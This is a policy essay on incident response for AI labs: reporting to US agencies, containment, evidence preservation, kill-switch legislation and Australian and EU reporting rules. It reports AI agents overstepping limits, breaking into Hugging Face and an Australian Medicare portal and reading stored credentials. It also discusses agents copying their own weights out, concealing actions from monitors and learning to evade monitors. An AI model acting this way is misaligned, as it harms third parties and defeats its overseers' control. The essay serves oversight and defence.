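CISA can send technical help, and it also uses reports to protect other companies. One company may see odd logins, another may find malicious software, and a third may lose a service. SC Media's *One report, many missions* explains that these events can look unrelated until CISA compares the reports. CISA can then warn likely targets. On 9 November, it introduced a more detailed form that uses a standard vocabulary for attack techniques, which should make reports easier to compare.

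The new form suits intrusions better than control incidents. MeriTalk reports that it includes questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats. An AI agent that nobody instructed is none of these, although it may use a hacker's techniques. A lab should say in the first sentence of its report that the source was its own agent, because otherwise CISA's analysts might start looking for a criminal group.

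CAISSI and the NSA's centre can study what the agent did and use it in tests or guidance. The NSA can also compare the details with foreign intelligence, though a lab may never hear the result. Even after a good alert, an agency can help contain the damage and close the case without anyone finding out why the agent misbehaved. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current rules don't reliably lead to independent investigations, and that the voluntary ones after the Hugging Face breach left important questions unanswered.

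### Exercises and the 2025 playbook

CISA began rehearsing for AI incidents in June 2024, two years before the Hugging Face breach. More than 50 experts from government and industry met at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, for a four-hour discussion of a simulated attack involving an AI system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. They looked at what companies and agencies should tell each other and at weaknesses in their response plans. The article gives these aims but no results, such as how quickly anyone made a call or what they left out.

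CISA said it would turn the lessons into a playbook and test it in a second exercise with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It held that exercise in September 2024 and published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. The playbook creates no duty to report, but it has checklists of information that companies can volunteer about an incident or a weakness, and it describes how CISA analyses that information and passes it on.

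The first exercise used a definition of an incident that would have missed much of what happened in 2026. It covered incidents that endanger an AI system, other systems that the AI system enabled or created, or the information on any of them. Hugging Face's servers fell outside this definition because they belonged to a separate company and OpenAI's agents had neither enabled nor created them. A team that had rehearsed only this kind of incident would have practised calling CISA as a victim, but not calling to report that its own systems had caused an incident at another organisation.

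Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop asked for exercises on agent failures and for common report formats. NIST plans to examine what AI incident reports need to contain, including technical evidence and context, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It also plans to set up a community of specialists who could run exercises. A useful exercise would start on a weekend, with a lab that has found its agent in a third party's systems and can't reach the victim by phone.

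### Whether the agencies can cope

CAISSI has the most relevant expertise but very little money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). CAISSI also has no permanent head. One director was hired in April and lost the job within days, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in.

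Even before this turnover ended, the centre had fewer technical staff and less computing power than the companies it tests, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told CNN (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). It had still completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May. That experience would help it understand a lab's transcripts, but reading thousands of pages from a live incident is a different task. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up.

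If a lab volunteers details of a near-miss to CAISI, the White House may see them. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference, while others think the connection could bring the centre more influence and money.

CISA is short of staff and vulnerable to budget fights. In March 2026, a shutdown of its parent department forced it to cancel public meetings on the mandatory reporting rule, including one for the information technology sector, according to Mondaq's *CISA Announces Town Halls On Cyber Incident Reporting Rulemaking*. AI labs could have used that meeting to ask whether the rule would cover them. The cancellations don't prove that CISA would miss an emergency call, but a lab would be unwise to rely on CISA alone.

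### One front door or several

Michael leads the Super Intelligence Force's committee on reporting and response. He is assigned to review and develop ways for labs to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider making reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk.

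By 12 November, Michael was describing progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that he was working on the protocols with AI companies. Neither article specifies which agency will receive the notifications, how serious an incident has to be, or how many hours a lab will have.

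The most worrying term in the assignment is "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Users of popular chatbots try them constantly. If labs had to notify the government of each one that worked, a report of stolen model weights could end up in the same queue as thousands of reports of minor jailbreaks. Michael's committee will need a threshold for reporting, or at least a separate queue for emergencies.

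A single point of contact in government would spare a lab from choosing among agencies during an incident. SC Media's article argues that CISA should fill this role. A company that files a complete report with CISA should be able to rely on the government to pass it on to other agencies, with the original report's legal protections still attached. Those agencies would then ask the company questions only if their own work required it, so its engineers could concentrate on stopping the incident.

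*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, under which a developer would notify one government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering an incident. The agency could coordinate emergency containment and demand information about the cause. An incident would be any event that weakened a claim in the "national security case" that the developer had prepared before releasing the system to the public. This definition could catch problems before anyone was hurt. But agents often cause incidents during training and tests, when a developer might not have written its case yet.

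With a single point of contact, the response depends heavily on whoever receives the alert. A small or understaffed agency could become a bottleneck, and a generalist might send a control incident to the wrong team. The FBI and CISA also need different things from the first call. An FBI investigator wants to catch a thief who may not know that the lab has noticed the theft, while CISA may want to warn other companies quickly, which could alert the thief. Separate calls at least let each agency explain its needs to the lab.

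Industry may also create its own reporting channel. A coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, has proposed an exchange for reports on AI agents, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would have to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records. The exchange could spread lessons faster than the government does, but unlike law enforcement, it couldn't obtain search warrants.

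The best arrangement would probably be one form that goes to every relevant agency at once, with a direct line to the FBI for emergencies. The lab would write its account once, and no single office could hold it up. A lab can already get most of this by phoning the FBI, sending the same written alert to the FBI and CISA, and listing both recipients at the top so that each knows whom to call.

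## Containing the incident while investigators work

Once the FBI knows about an incident, the lab and the investigators both want to stop the harm and identify the culprit, and both need the logs preserved. They mostly disagree about timing. The lab's engineers would like to cut off the intruder and rebuild the servers as soon as possible. Investigators may prefer to watch for another day, because each new login can point to another stolen account, another victim or the intruder's identity.

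The disagreement is strongest after an intrusion, because a human suspect can notice the response and flee. After a control incident, the lab can usually stop its own agent without tipping anyone off.

### Cutting an intruder off or watching

The first edition of the Justice Department's *Best Practices for Victim Response and Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2015) accepted that a victim might either block an intruder or watch to learn the source and extent of the attack. NIST was more wary of watching in the 2012 edition of its incident-response guide, SP 800-61. It warned that an intruder left in place can gain further access, and that an organisation which knowingly allows this may be liable if the intruder attacks someone else. It advised responders to talk to their lawyers before choosing to watch.

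In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity*, cybersecurity agencies from five countries, including the United States, recommend that responders first collect the relevant files, logs and data, and then fix the problem in ways that don't alert the intruder. According to Security Magazine, the mistakes the agencies see include blocking the intruder's servers too early, after which defenders can no longer see the activity, and changing passwords too early, which may achieve little because the intruder probably has several.

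The case for watching a thief instead of cutting the connection depends on how much is left to steal. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and a thief copies them at 100 megabits per second. The full copy would take about 22 hours. A lab that noticed after an hour could let investigators trace the connection for a while and still stop the thief before most of the file was copied. At 10 gigabits per second, the copy would take about 13 minutes, and the lab should cut the connection without asking anyone. The lab could also slow the transfer, which might look like ordinary congestion to the thief. Once the thief has a complete copy, cutting the connection no longer protects those weights, so the lab loses less by watching.

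Under US law, the owner of a computer can let the FBI intercept an intruder's communications on it without a wiretap order, as long as the interception is part of a lawful investigation and captures only the intruder's traffic. This exception applies only to trespassers, so it wouldn't normally cover an employee whose contract gives them access to the system.

### Stopping an agent

In a control incident, the lab gains little by waiting. It owns the machines and, if its logging worked, already has a record of what the agent read and did. Meanwhile, the agent may be harming someone else. In July, OpenAI's agents kept reading stored passwords and keys for hours after the first alert. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk.

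The October 2026 federal practices therefore rely on decisions made in advance. NIST and its co-authors advise each lab to write a policy for responding to defined scenarios, and to build systems that enforce it automatically. The Vanguard USA reports that the policy should cover failed controls and broken or tampered monitors as well as misbehaviour. If a monitor goes down, the lab should be ready to stop the agents it can no longer see, even without evidence that they've misbehaved.

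During an incident, the lab should shut down the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents, according to National Law Review. It should then check whether the paused agents took part or have the same weakness. The lab has to judge which agents count as similar. Copies of the same model in the same kind of test clearly count, and any agent that shares their passwords or message channels probably does too. A lab with hundreds of runs under way could lose a lot of work by pausing agents, which gives engineers a reason to define "similar" too narrowly.

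Because stopping the program isn't enough, the practices also call for labs to revoke any credentials the agent accessed, rebuild the environments it compromised, and remove backdoors and hidden communication channels. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar complains that the monitoring practice covers the model, its supporting software, the host machine and the network, but omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. This omission could matter for containment because an access token an agent obtained may keep working after the agent has stopped.

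Immediate shutdown is not always safe or sufficient. If an agent is running machinery or a service that people depend on, the lab may need to hand the work to a backup system first. An agent that has copied its weights to an outside server may keep running there after the lab shuts down its own copy. If an outsider planted the agent's instructions, that person may notice the shutdown, but the lab should usually stop the agent anyway, since the planted text should be in the logs and the company under attack has no reason to wait.

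### Keeping the evidence

Engineers want to wipe a compromised machine because they no longer trust it, but investigators want it left untouched. The Justice Department's guidance, revised in 2018, recommends that the victim make a forensic image (an exact copy of the affected computer) and keep notes on every step it takes. Investigators can then work from the copy while engineers rebuild the machine. The copy should include the machine's working memory, which is lost when the machine shuts down.

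After a control incident, the model is also evidence. National Law Review lists what labs should preserve, to the extent needed for an investigation, under the federal practices.

- The model's weights and its checkpoints, the versions saved during training. Training changes a model continually, so a week later the version that misbehaved may no longer exist.
- The environment in which the agent was working, and the logs of its test area and network.
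- The actions and requests that the controls rejected, which can show what else the agent tried.
- Time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs from which someone could reconstruct the agent's actions and reasoning.

To prevent incidents, the agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, meaning computing environments that the lab discards after each run, so that an agent can't keep anything hidden in them. This makes an investigation harder because investigators can't examine a discarded environment. A lab that follows this advice has to copy the logs elsewhere while the run is still going.

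Logs can also contain customers' prompts and other private material. MeriTalk reports that workshop participants saw a tension between keeping such records for investigators and protecting the people in them. National Law Review suggests that companies reconcile preservation practices with their privacy rules and deletion schedules before an incident. Otherwise, engineers may have to work out during the incident whether a privacy policy requires the company to delete evidence.

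SP 800-61, on which the federal practices build, also needs work, according to an abstract by Robert Saul that NIST (2026) published for the workshop. Saul, who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued that when the asset under attack is a model or an agent, responders have to rethink all four phases of their work: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review afterwards. NIST dropped this four-phase model from the 2025 edition of the guide, though many companies still use it. In practice, the phases overlap. NIST wrote in an older version of the guide that responders often go back to detection and analysis during containment.

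### Warning affected parties or staying quiet

After an intrusion, a lab may find signs that the same thief has attacked other companies. Those companies need to know, but the thief could learn of a warning if it leaks. The Justice Department suggests that it may be better to notify other victims through law enforcement, which can coordinate the warnings with the investigation and avoid naming the lab.

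In a control incident, the lab rarely has a good reason to stay silent, because there is usually no suspect to tip off and the affected party may have a security hole in its systems. According to the Mitiga executive, four labs disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and about half of them reached an outside party. He counts more than 80 himself, though he sells security services and hasn't published the list.

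The affected party can also contribute sign-in records and server logs. These are independent of anything the agent wrote, so investigators can use them to find gaps in the lab's account. If the affected party is a civilian federal agency, the lab should expect its staff to follow the standard procedure in CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024).

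### Checking containment before a restart

In July 2026, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service, and agents were back on the public internet a day later. Federal practice on recovery is meant to prevent this. National Law Review lists what a lab should do before it restarts its agents.

1. Rebuild from verified copies of the weights, the code and the tool settings.
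2. Patch or report every weakness that the agent exploited.
3. Confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work.
4. Show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions against them.
5. Record the decision to restart and the risk that remains.

The replay is the most demanding of these tests, but it only covers what the agent did last time. A more capable model, or the same model in another run, may find a different way out, so the lab also needs people to look for new escape routes before it restarts.

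If the incident happened during training, a lab could train the model on examples of the bad behaviour and penalise whatever its monitors caught. But this might teach the model to avoid the monitors instead of behaving better. The practices call for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

Containing an incident takes time, and idle computers are expensive. If a lab pays $2 an hour for each of 10,000 chips, a day's pause costs $480,000. Senior leaders have to find the risk acceptable before a restart, but they are also responsible for the schedule. Investigators don't work to that schedule and may still want the old environment after the engineers have finished with it. If the lab keeps a complete copy of that environment, it can restart before the investigation ends.

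### Google and Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, worked on the software for the company's AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google did not detect this until he uploaded more files in December 2023.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2023 | Ding uploads more files to another personal account |
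| 8 December | He tells a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
| 14 December | He books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January |
| 26 December | He resigns |
| 29 December | Google learns that he has presented himself in Beijing as a start-up's chief executive. It suspends his access, locks his laptop remotely and finds the earlier uploads |
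| 6 January 2024 | The FBI carries out its first search |
| 13 January | The FBI searches his accounts, where the files still are |

On 8 December, Google settled for Ding's promise to delete the stolen material. Keeping that promise would have destroyed evidence of his crime. He didn't keep it, and according to prosecutors he downloaded the material to his personal computer that same month (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding also learned from the interview that Google was watching him, though he may have planned to leave anyway. Google could have searched his network history before interviewing him, without alerting anyone. It found his earlier uploads this way three weeks later.

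By 29 December, an open lockout was hard to avoid because Ding had a week left at the company and staff had just learned that he was running a competitor. The FBI still carried out its search the day before his flight. The indictment gives no date for Google's call to the FBI, so it isn't clear how much of the eight days between the lockout and the search was spent getting a warrant. Google has said that it cooperated with law enforcement, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

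In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the trade-secret convictions stand. He ruled that prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

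On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reports nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. The standard range was zero to six months. The judge thought that was too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*).

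The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October, the State Department imposed sanctions on his start-up, on an incubator that had funded it and on three related Chinese companies (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

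Quietly watching Ding for longer probably wouldn't have helped Google give prosecutors a much stronger case. The conduct behind the espionage counts had ended by April 2023, and evidence about his plans in December wouldn't easily have proved what he intended a year earlier. Google could have helped more by noticing the uploads while they were happening.

### Anthropic and GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack other organisations. Anthropic judged that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

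Human suspects were working through Anthropic's systems, so the lab had the usual choice between stopping the activity and watching it. It had this choice even though the incident was neither an intrusion, since the hackers hadn't broken into Anthropic, nor a control incident, since the model was following their instructions.

Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes how the company acted against an operation while still investigating it. Over about ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations as appropriate, and coordinated with the authorities as it gathered useful evidence.

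The hackers could have learned from any ban that Anthropic had noticed them, and might then have opened new accounts or moved to another company's model. If Anthropic had waited and banned all the accounts together, it might have mapped more of the network, but it would also have knowingly let the hackers keep using its product to attack banks and government agencies. As the provider, Anthropic could keep a record of the hackers' requests up to each ban, so it had less to gain from watching than a company that sees only an intruder's traces on its servers.

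Anthropic hasn't published the dates of the bans or named the authorities, so outsiders can't tell whether an agency asked it to leave an account open for a day. The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic detected it.

### The first 48 hours

The two schedules below are hypothetical. In one, an outsider is copying a lab's weights, and in the other, the lab's AI agent has entered another company's systems. Times are counted from detection, and the alert is in bold.

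| Time | Stolen weights | Control incident |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | The responder on call stops or slows the transfer and phones the security chief on a line outside the lab's network. | The responder on call stops the agent, pauses similar ones and cuts their network access. |
| 1 hour | **The security chief phones the FBI** and asks whether to leave the intruder's other access open. | The security chief phones the company that the agent entered, and **then phones the FBI.** |
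| 6 hours | Engineers quietly copy memory, disks and logs to storage that the intruder can't reach. The FBI asks the host of the receiving server to preserve its records. | Engineers save the weights, checkpoints and logs, and revoke every credential the agent accessed. The affected company closes the weakness on its side. |
| 12 hours | The lab sends CISA a written alert. The chief executive and the FBI agree how long to watch and what would end the watch early. | The lab sends CISA a written alert. Engineers search old logs for other agents and other victims. |
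| 24 hours | The FBI applies for warrants. Engineers list every account and machine that the intruder has used. | The lab gives transcripts to the affected company. The FBI interviews the lab's staff if it has opened a case. |
| 36 hours | Engineers close all the intruder's access at once, ideally as the FBI carries out a search. | Staff check the timeline by hand and look for backdoors and hidden channels. |
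| 48 hours | Engineers rebuild the servers. CISA warns other likely targets. The general counsel confirms which reports are due. | Engineers start rebuilding, but the agents stay off. The general counsel confirms which reports are due, and the lab sends first details to CAISSI and the NSA's centre. |

The lab calls the FBI within an hour in both cases. After the theft, it calls before doing most of the containment, because the FBI may want input on it. In the control incident, the AI agent has already stopped before the lab calls.

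Leaving an account open to watch the intruder is the riskiest part of the plan for stolen weights. The FBI can ask for this, but the lab owns the systems and will normally make the final decision. The lab should agree to a fixed end time and a short list of events that would end the watch sooner, such as the intruder starting on a second model or reaching customer data. Warrants can take longer than a day, and the FBI may decline to open a case. If investigators haven't asked for more time by hour 12, the lab should cut off the intruder's access.

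If the thief might be an employee, the lab should tell as few people as possible and check that the suspect isn't on the response team.

### What only the state can do

A lab can search its own servers, but the most useful evidence may be outside them. Google, for example, could lock Ding's work laptop but could not force access to what he kept at home. The FBI can require an internet or cloud provider to preserve an account's records for 90 days, and can extend that for another 90. With a warrant, it can also read the account's contents, search a home and seize equipment.

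Investigators can also clean up machines that belong to other people. In April 2021, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed hackers' backdoors from hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's Exchange email software. With a court's permission, the FBI copied each backdoor as evidence and then deleted it remotely. It left the owners to fix the underlying weakness and look for other malicious software.

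If an agent planted hidden programs on hundreds of machines, the lab might want the FBI to remove them remotely, as it has in past hacking cases. A single federal judge can authorise remote searches in some hacking investigations when the damaged computers are in five or more judicial districts. But the investigation must concern a crime, and the relevant crimes generally require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. If nobody instructed the agent, the FBI might struggle to show that anyone committed one. No court appears to have considered a request to search computers remotely in such a case.

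A lab may not break into someone else's computer to contain the incident itself. Suppose it traces its stolen weights to a server owned by a small design company, whose staff do not know the file is there. The lab's engineers could perhaps get in and delete it. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, forbids access without authorisation and has no exception for someone recovering their own property. It does exempt lawfully authorised police and intelligence work. The Justice Department also warns victims that attackers often work from computers they have taken over, so a victim who hacks back may damage another victim's system. Deleting the file would also gain the lab little, since the thief may have other copies, and it would remove evidence and reveal that the lab had found the server.

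The lab can legally phone the design company or its hosting provider and ask them to take the server offline and keep the data. In extraordinary circumstances, it can also ask a federal civil court to order the seizure of stolen trade secrets without warning whoever holds them. Law enforcement officers carry out the seizure, and the lab is not allowed to take part. If the server is abroad, American investigators will usually need help from foreign police.

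The same limits apply after a control incident. Even if the lab still has the passwords its agent used and its engineers want to repair the damage, they need the affected company's permission to enter its systems. Without it, they would be breaking in a second time and altering the evidence of the first break-in.

### Who could order a shutdown

In the United States, the lab normally decides whether to switch off a misbehaving model. A court could order a shutdown in a lawsuit, and the FBI could seize servers under a warrant, but neither would stop an agent quickly. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies need emergency protocols for when people fail to restrain an autonomous AI system.

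Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA's director, order a company to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". The secretary would first consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence.

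The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at market prices. It applies only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Any of four events would count as a covered incident.

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
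- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by getting access to its own weights without permission.

Three of these require no injury or damage, so the bill would apply much earlier than the state AI laws usually do. But it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three break-ins all began in tests, so either lab could argue that no covered incident had occurred. The government could reply that the testing ended once the agent reached a real company, especially since the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment. The bill does not define "structured testing", so a court might have to decide.

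The law may also not cover unreleased models. Its definition of a covered company refers to technology that the company offers to others, so a lab could argue that the law does not apply to a model it uses only internally. That could exclude some of the systems that most need an off switch, because labs often test new models before they finish adding safeguards.

The procedure favours speed. A company would have to carry out an order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the operating data the system records), warn users and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or the telemetry. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey while it waited for an answer. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal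 appeals court within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The duty to preserve weights and telemetry would help investigators, because a company rushing to comply with a shutdown order might otherwise delete something they need. An order would still depend on somebody telling CISA in time, and the bill would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face for about two days. In a similar case, unless the lab reported much sooner than the bill required, the secretary's order would come long after the agents had finished.

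A shutdown order would turn off the lab's own copy of a model, but it would not stop a human thief from running the stolen copy on other computers. Like the reporting bills, the AI Kill Switch Act will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it.

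## Reporting duties to governments outside the United States

On 18 June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. No Australian law required the company to report the incident. The European Union, China and India have stricter rules on paper, and the Medicare case is a good test of whether such rules would have led to an earlier warning.

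### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The agent ran on an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. Canberra time on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records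 or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, while searching through billions of old test and training runs. OpenAI emailed the Australian government 29 days later. The company said it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, in an inbox for security tips from the public run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Katy Gallagher, the minister in charge, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes (Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*). Staff found the message on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began to validate it on Monday. On Tuesday 15 September, more than five days after OpenAI's warning,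 they confirmed the weakness, told the Australian Signals Directorate and took the portal offline.

The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. By then, Gallagher's staff were worried that OpenAI would announce it before the government was ready. Services Australia's security chief said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without both sides' approval.

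Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, an OpenAI executive called the company's response "not good enough".

His deputy, Richard Marles, described the agent's contact with three other government websites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The documents released in November suggest that the agent's visit to one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's website, was closer to a near miss.

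Australia's laws on reporting cyber incidents apply to whoever runs the system or holds the data. Certain operators of critical infrastructure must report incidents, as an Australian minister noted in CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, they have 12 hours if the impact is significant and 72 hours for less serious cases. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation that suspects a serious breach of personal information has 30 days to assess it. If the suspicion proves right, the organisation must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable. Neither law requires a lab to report that its agent has broken into someone else's server.

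Even where a law applies, organisations can miss the deadline. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, Services Australia reported 165 breaches of personal data to the privacy regulator over seven years. In 117 of those cases, it took at least 50 days to report the breach after learning of it, longer than OpenAI's 29 days.

### What Australia has agreed to do

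The Australian government ordered a rapid review of how it handles cyber incidents caused by AI. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies. Jose wrote in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that Australia "will require" companies to report breaches.

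The third recommendation is weaker. It asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Ministers accepted it and so agreed to consider a reporting law, but as EconoTimes points out, the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date.

The Australian government plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cyber incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It expects to give more details of its national AI standards by the end of 2026 and to introduce a bill in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that whether to report was currently up to them.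 A law therefore looks likely, but until it takes effect, a lab whose agent breaks into an Australian agency can still choose not to report it.

The hardest part of the law to draft may be the definition of what triggers a report. The recommendation mentions both cyber incidents and "misaligned behaviour", which means a model acting against its developer's intentions. That would cover control incidents that involve no hacking. But models also misbehave in small ways during ordinary tests, so the law would need a severity threshold.

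The length of the deadline is also unclear, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a compilation of other outlets' reports. It says companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, and agencies will get clearer instructions on how to pass on reports of incidents. Those instructions could matter as much as the deadline, since Services Australia took five days to tell the Australian Signals Directorate about an email it already had.

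The government has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore can't see the review's conclusions about OpenAI's delay in August or the agency's delay in September.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the EU AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

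Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU AI Act's phrase "without undue delay" is vague, so the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets four deadlines for a first report to the AI Office. The Code is voluntary, but a lab can use it to demonstrate that it complies with the Act.

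- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying out its own weights.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment.

The reporting period starts when the lab learns, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. The lab must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

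If an intruder copied a model's weights without hurting anyone, the American state laws on AI would not require a report, but a lab that follows the European code would have to report the theft within five days. The code sets the same deadline when an agent copies its own weights, and in that case California's law might also require a report.

However, the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention stolen weights. A lab that hasn't signed the code could argue that a theft is not an "incident or malfunction" of an AI system, and that nobody has yet suffered any of the four kinds of harm. The Commission might reject that argument, but it would have to rely on the Act's more general wording. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

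The reporting duty took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it against these providers until 2 August 2026. The EU kept this date when it agreed a package of changes to its digital rules, according to Mondaq. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a lab with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

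### European rules for victims and software makers

Other European laws mostly require reports from the organisation that suffered the incident. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, companies and public bodies in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure must report significant incidents to a national incident team or regulator. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. Mondaq notes that the deadlines are the same whether a person or an AI agent carried out the attack.

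Member states can set shorter deadlines. Cyprus requires an early warning within six hours, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026), which covers a report by the Digital Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body. The report cautions that a deadline has limited value if the team receiving the warnings can't act on them.

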